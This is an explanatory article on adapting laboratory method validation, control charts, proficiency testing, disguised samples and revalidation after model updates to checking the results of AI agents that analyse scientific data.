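The guideline gives the detection limit as 3.3*σ*/*S*. For the lake, *σ* is the standard deviation of the slopes that the pipeline reports for tables with no trend, and *S* is the increase in the reported slope for each unit of planted trend. If *σ* is 0.10 °C per decade and *S* is 1, the detection limit is 0.33 °C per decade. A cutoff that raises a false alarm on 5% of trendless tables misses 5% of real trends of that size. The quantitation limit, the smallest trend that the pipeline can measure reliably, is 10*σ*/*S*, or 1.0 °C per decade.

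For accuracy, the guideline suggests three measurements at each of three concentrations. Nine results can be enough for an instrument with small, normally distributed errors, but they are too few for an agent that is usually right and occasionally picks the wrong column. Nine correct runs in a row rule out only error rates above 28%, at 95% confidence.

Under EMA's guideline, laboratories should also set the pass criteria in advance and design the validation study around the number of repeats they use in routine work. Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of independent runs. The majority answer from five runs will be correct 94% of the time, so a researcher who validates the majority of five but then runs the agent once will expect 94% accuracy and get 80%. Repeating the run won't help if the agent makes the same mistake every time.

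Under the guideline, a laboratory should describe each step of its procedure in detail. An agent may choose different steps each time, so a researcher can validate either a saved script or the agent with its model version, prompt and tools fixed.

### Control samples in every run

A control chart shows whether a validated method is still working. The laboratory measures the same control material in every run and plots the results in order, with lines at the mean and at two and three standard deviations on either side.

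It could reject every run whose control falls more than two SD from the mean. But 4.5% of correct values fall outside those limits, as WHO's *Westgard Multirule System*, a training sheet, points out. James Westgard therefore combined several rules, two of which are:

- Reject the run if one control result is more than three SD from the mean.
- Reject the run if two results in a row are more than two SD from the mean on the same side.

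The next table applies them to invented results for a glucose control with a mean of 100 mg/dL and an SD of 2.

| Run | Result (mg/dL) | Distance from mean (SD) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | +0.5 | Accept |
| 2 | 98 | −1.0 | Accept |
| 3 | 105 | +2.5 | Accept, but watch the next run |
| 4 | 99 | −0.5 | Accept |
| 5 | 105 | +2.5 | Accept, but watch the next run |
| 6 | 105 | +2.5 | Reject: two in a row above +2 SD |
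| 7, after recalibration | 100 | 0.0 | Accept |
| 8 | 93 | −3.5 | Reject: beyond 3 SD |

The two rules together reject only about 0.4% of correct runs, but they are slower to detect a fault. If the instrument drifts upwards by two SD, a simple two-SD limit has a 75% chance of catching the drift within two runs, while these two rules have a 41% chance. The full procedure described in *Westgard Rules* uses five rules.

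A researcher can include the invented lake table in every batch that an agent analyses and chart the slope the agent reports. A saved script doesn't need a chart because it should return the same slope every time, so any change beyond rounding is a reason to stop.

### Samples from an outside body

In a proficiency test, an organizer sends the same material to many laboratories and scores their answers. A common score is

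*z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the standard deviation that the organizer considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score beyond 3 in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable. If a cholesterol sample has an accepted value of 200 mg/dL and *σ* is 5, a laboratory that reports 212 scores 2.4 and should look for a cause. One that reports 216 scores 3.2 and fails.

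Organizers often take *X* from the participants' own results, which works badly if most participants make the same mistake. Suppose 30 of 40 agents run on the same language model and all 30 read the air-temperature column by mistake. The median slope will be wrong, and the ten agents that chose the right column will score badly. A test of agents therefore needs an accepted value from outside the group.

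### US rules and the international standard

In the United States, laboratories that test patients' samples must follow regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which use fixed limits instead of *z*-scores for many tests. In *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), CMS, the federal agency that runs the programme, describes how it revised these limits. It expressed them as percentages where possible, and test organizers tried out the proposed limits on real results. Laboratories have had to meet the new rules since 1 January 2025, according to a CMS notice (2023).

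The limits can differ between organizations. In one survey, for a blood test used to monitor diabetes, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) grades each result twice, once against the 8% error that CLIA allows and once against the 6% that CAP's own checklist allows. If the target is 7.0, a laboratory that reports 7.5 meets the CLIA limit but not the CAP limit.

For tests that identify fungi, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 493.915* requires at least three rounds a year with at least five samples each, and the pass mark is 80%. This is lenient, because a laboratory that gets one sample in five wrong on average has a 74% chance of passing a five-sample round. With a pass mark of 100%, its chance would be 33%. COLA's *New Proficiency Testing Rules* (2024), a bulletin from a laboratory accreditor, reports that the new rules raised the pass mark from 80% to 100% for one test, the screening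 of blood for unexpected antibodies.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument. Failing a test undermines any claim to accuracy, though passing one doesn't guarantee accurate results in real cases.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires laboratories to validate methods they have developed or modified, monitor the validity of their results, and compare their performance with that of other laboratories where a suitable comparison exists. They must validate a method again if a change to it affects the original validation.

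### Tests that consist of data files

Some proficiency test organizers send data files instead of specimens, which tests only the analysis. These tests are the closest existing model for a proficiency test of AI agents.

In *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) sent sequencing data from five real patients, with descriptions of their symptoms, to Chinese laboratories that offered genetic diagnosis. The laboratories analyzed the data with pipelines they had already validated for patients. Of the 49 laboratories that returned usable results, seven (14%) failed to report all the disease-causing variants correctly.

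Zhang and colleagues list the reasons for eight wrong results. The laboratory's software failed to detect the variant in only one case. Two were clerical errors, in which the laboratory found the right variant but reported another. Two laboratories misread the patient's symptoms and filtered out the correct answer, one assumed the wrong pattern of inheritance, and one gave a variant the wrong name. The last error came from a bug in a script that sometimes stopped labelling variants partway through a family's data. A score for variant detection alone, like those for the Genome in a Bottle samples, would have missed most of these mistakes.

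The College of American Pathologists has run a similar programme for cancer testing since 2016, using data files with mutations written into them. *Four-Year Laboratory Performance of the First College of American Pathologists In Silico* (Furtado, Souers and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 78 laboratories over four years. Laboratories using one brand of sequencer missed 10.0% of the mutations, and those using another missed 5.2%. False positives were rare, at about 0.2%. Most of the missed mutations changed several letters at once or were present in less than a quarter of the DNA.

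Brinkmann, Andrusch and colleagues (2019), in *Proficiency Testing of Virus Diagnostics Based on Bioinformatics Analysis*, also asked the participants for a conclusion. They simulated 6.3 million reads from the brain of a fictitious boy who had died after a year of worsening symptoms, included reads from four viruses, and sent the data to 13 European institutes. All 13 found the herpesvirus and 12 found an altered measles virus, but only four found a new bornavirus, which had 500 reads and 55% similarity to its reference sequence. One institute reported 8,361 herpesvirus reads when the file contained 2,000.

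The case described a fatal brain disease that measles can cause, although herpes and the bornavirus could have caused similar symptoms. Six institutes named the measles disease alone, two named it together with herpes, three named herpes alone and two named the bornavirus. Four institutes found the measles virus but left the disease out of their diagnosis. Agents in the *DISCERN* tests had a similar weakness.

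### Disguised samples

Laboratories usually know which samples are tests, so they may treat them with extra care. Several studies have measured the effect by also sending test samples disguised as ordinary work.

In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) sent the same blood samples to up to 42 certified laboratories, both declared as proficiency tests and disguised as patient samples. The laboratories got unacceptable results for 4.5% of the declared samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, seven of 22 laboratories passed the declared test but would have failed on the disguised samples. Parsons and colleagues still consider most of the differences too small to matter to patients.

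EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a US government trial with lead in dust and paint. All the participating laboratories had passed a declared round, in which they knew they were being tested. When their customers included samples from the same batches in routine orders without saying so, about 11% of the results fell outside that round's limits. Each laboratory had analysed only one declared sample of each type, so chance may explain part of the difference. Some of the worst results were reporting errors, but a customer would still have acted on them.

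Easier specimens, as well as extra care, could explain why laboratories do better in declared tests. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) found that laboratories misidentified several fungi more often in patients' specimens than in declared tests, though not the common yeast *Candida albicans*. The declared tests used ideal specimens grown under the best conditions, which may have made them easier. The gap also isn't universal. Fifty soil laboratories in Brazil gave satisfactory results for more than 93% of measurements in both kinds of test.

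When an AI agent does the analysis, much of the extra care may come from the person running it. Someone who knows that a file is a test may write a more careful prompt, watch the run and repeat it if the answer looks odd. To avoid this, a colleague can put the known-answer file among the real ones, with an ordinary name and the usual request, without telling the agent or its operator. Physicists did much the same with their blind injections. Disguising a test is also cheaper with an AI agent than in a laboratory, where the US trial had to recruit customers and pay for their analyses. Even so, the Houston Forensic Science Center runs disguised tests in six of its sections, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019).

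### Revalidation after a model update

When a laboratory changes a validated method, EMA's guideline calls for partial or full revalidation, depending on which properties the change affects. A new lamp, for example, might affect only the detection limit. When a laboratory replaces an AI agent's language model, any choice in the analysis can change, and nobody can predict which, so it is safest to repeat all the checks.

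When a method moves to another laboratory, the guideline also suggests analysing representative samples in both places and comparing the results. A researcher can do the same with the old and new models, but needs enough runs. If the success rate falls from 95% to 85%, 20 runs of each model will typically give 19 and 17 successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs of each, the expected 95 and 85 successes would be fairly strong evidence of a decline.

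The FDA can approve some changes to medical device software in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency finalized its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

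These plans apply to medical devices and work because the manufacturer controls the updates. A scientist who rents a model from an AI company doesn't control its updates, and the company may change or retire the model at any time. The scientist can still apply the main idea by recording the model version with every result and writing down, before any update, which tests a new version must pass.

### Pipelines that run only once

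A hospital may use one method on thousands of patients, but many research pipelines run once, so validating them can take more time than it saves. Suppose a known-answer check takes two days to build, the analysis has a 20% chance of containing an error, and the check detects 60% of errors. The check will catch an error 12% of the time, so it saves time on average only if an undetected error would waste more than about 17 days of work (2/0.12).

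However, much of a one-off analysis is made up of steps that recur in other analyses, such as reading a file format, converting units or matching records to calibrations. If ten analyses share the same check, the break-even point falls to less than two days. Similarly, EMA's guideline allows a laboratory that applies an established method to a new drug product to shorten the validation if it can justify this scientifically.

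Validating the steps separately does not test the connections between them or the choices that are new in each analysis, which is where most of the mistakes in the Chinese survey arose. *When tests don't fit the rules*, which discusses sequencing tests for infections, likewise accepts simulated data as evidence about the software but concludes that developers still need to validate the whole workflow. The agent should therefore do at least one known-answer run, from the raw file to the written conclusion, even for a one-off analysis built from tested steps.
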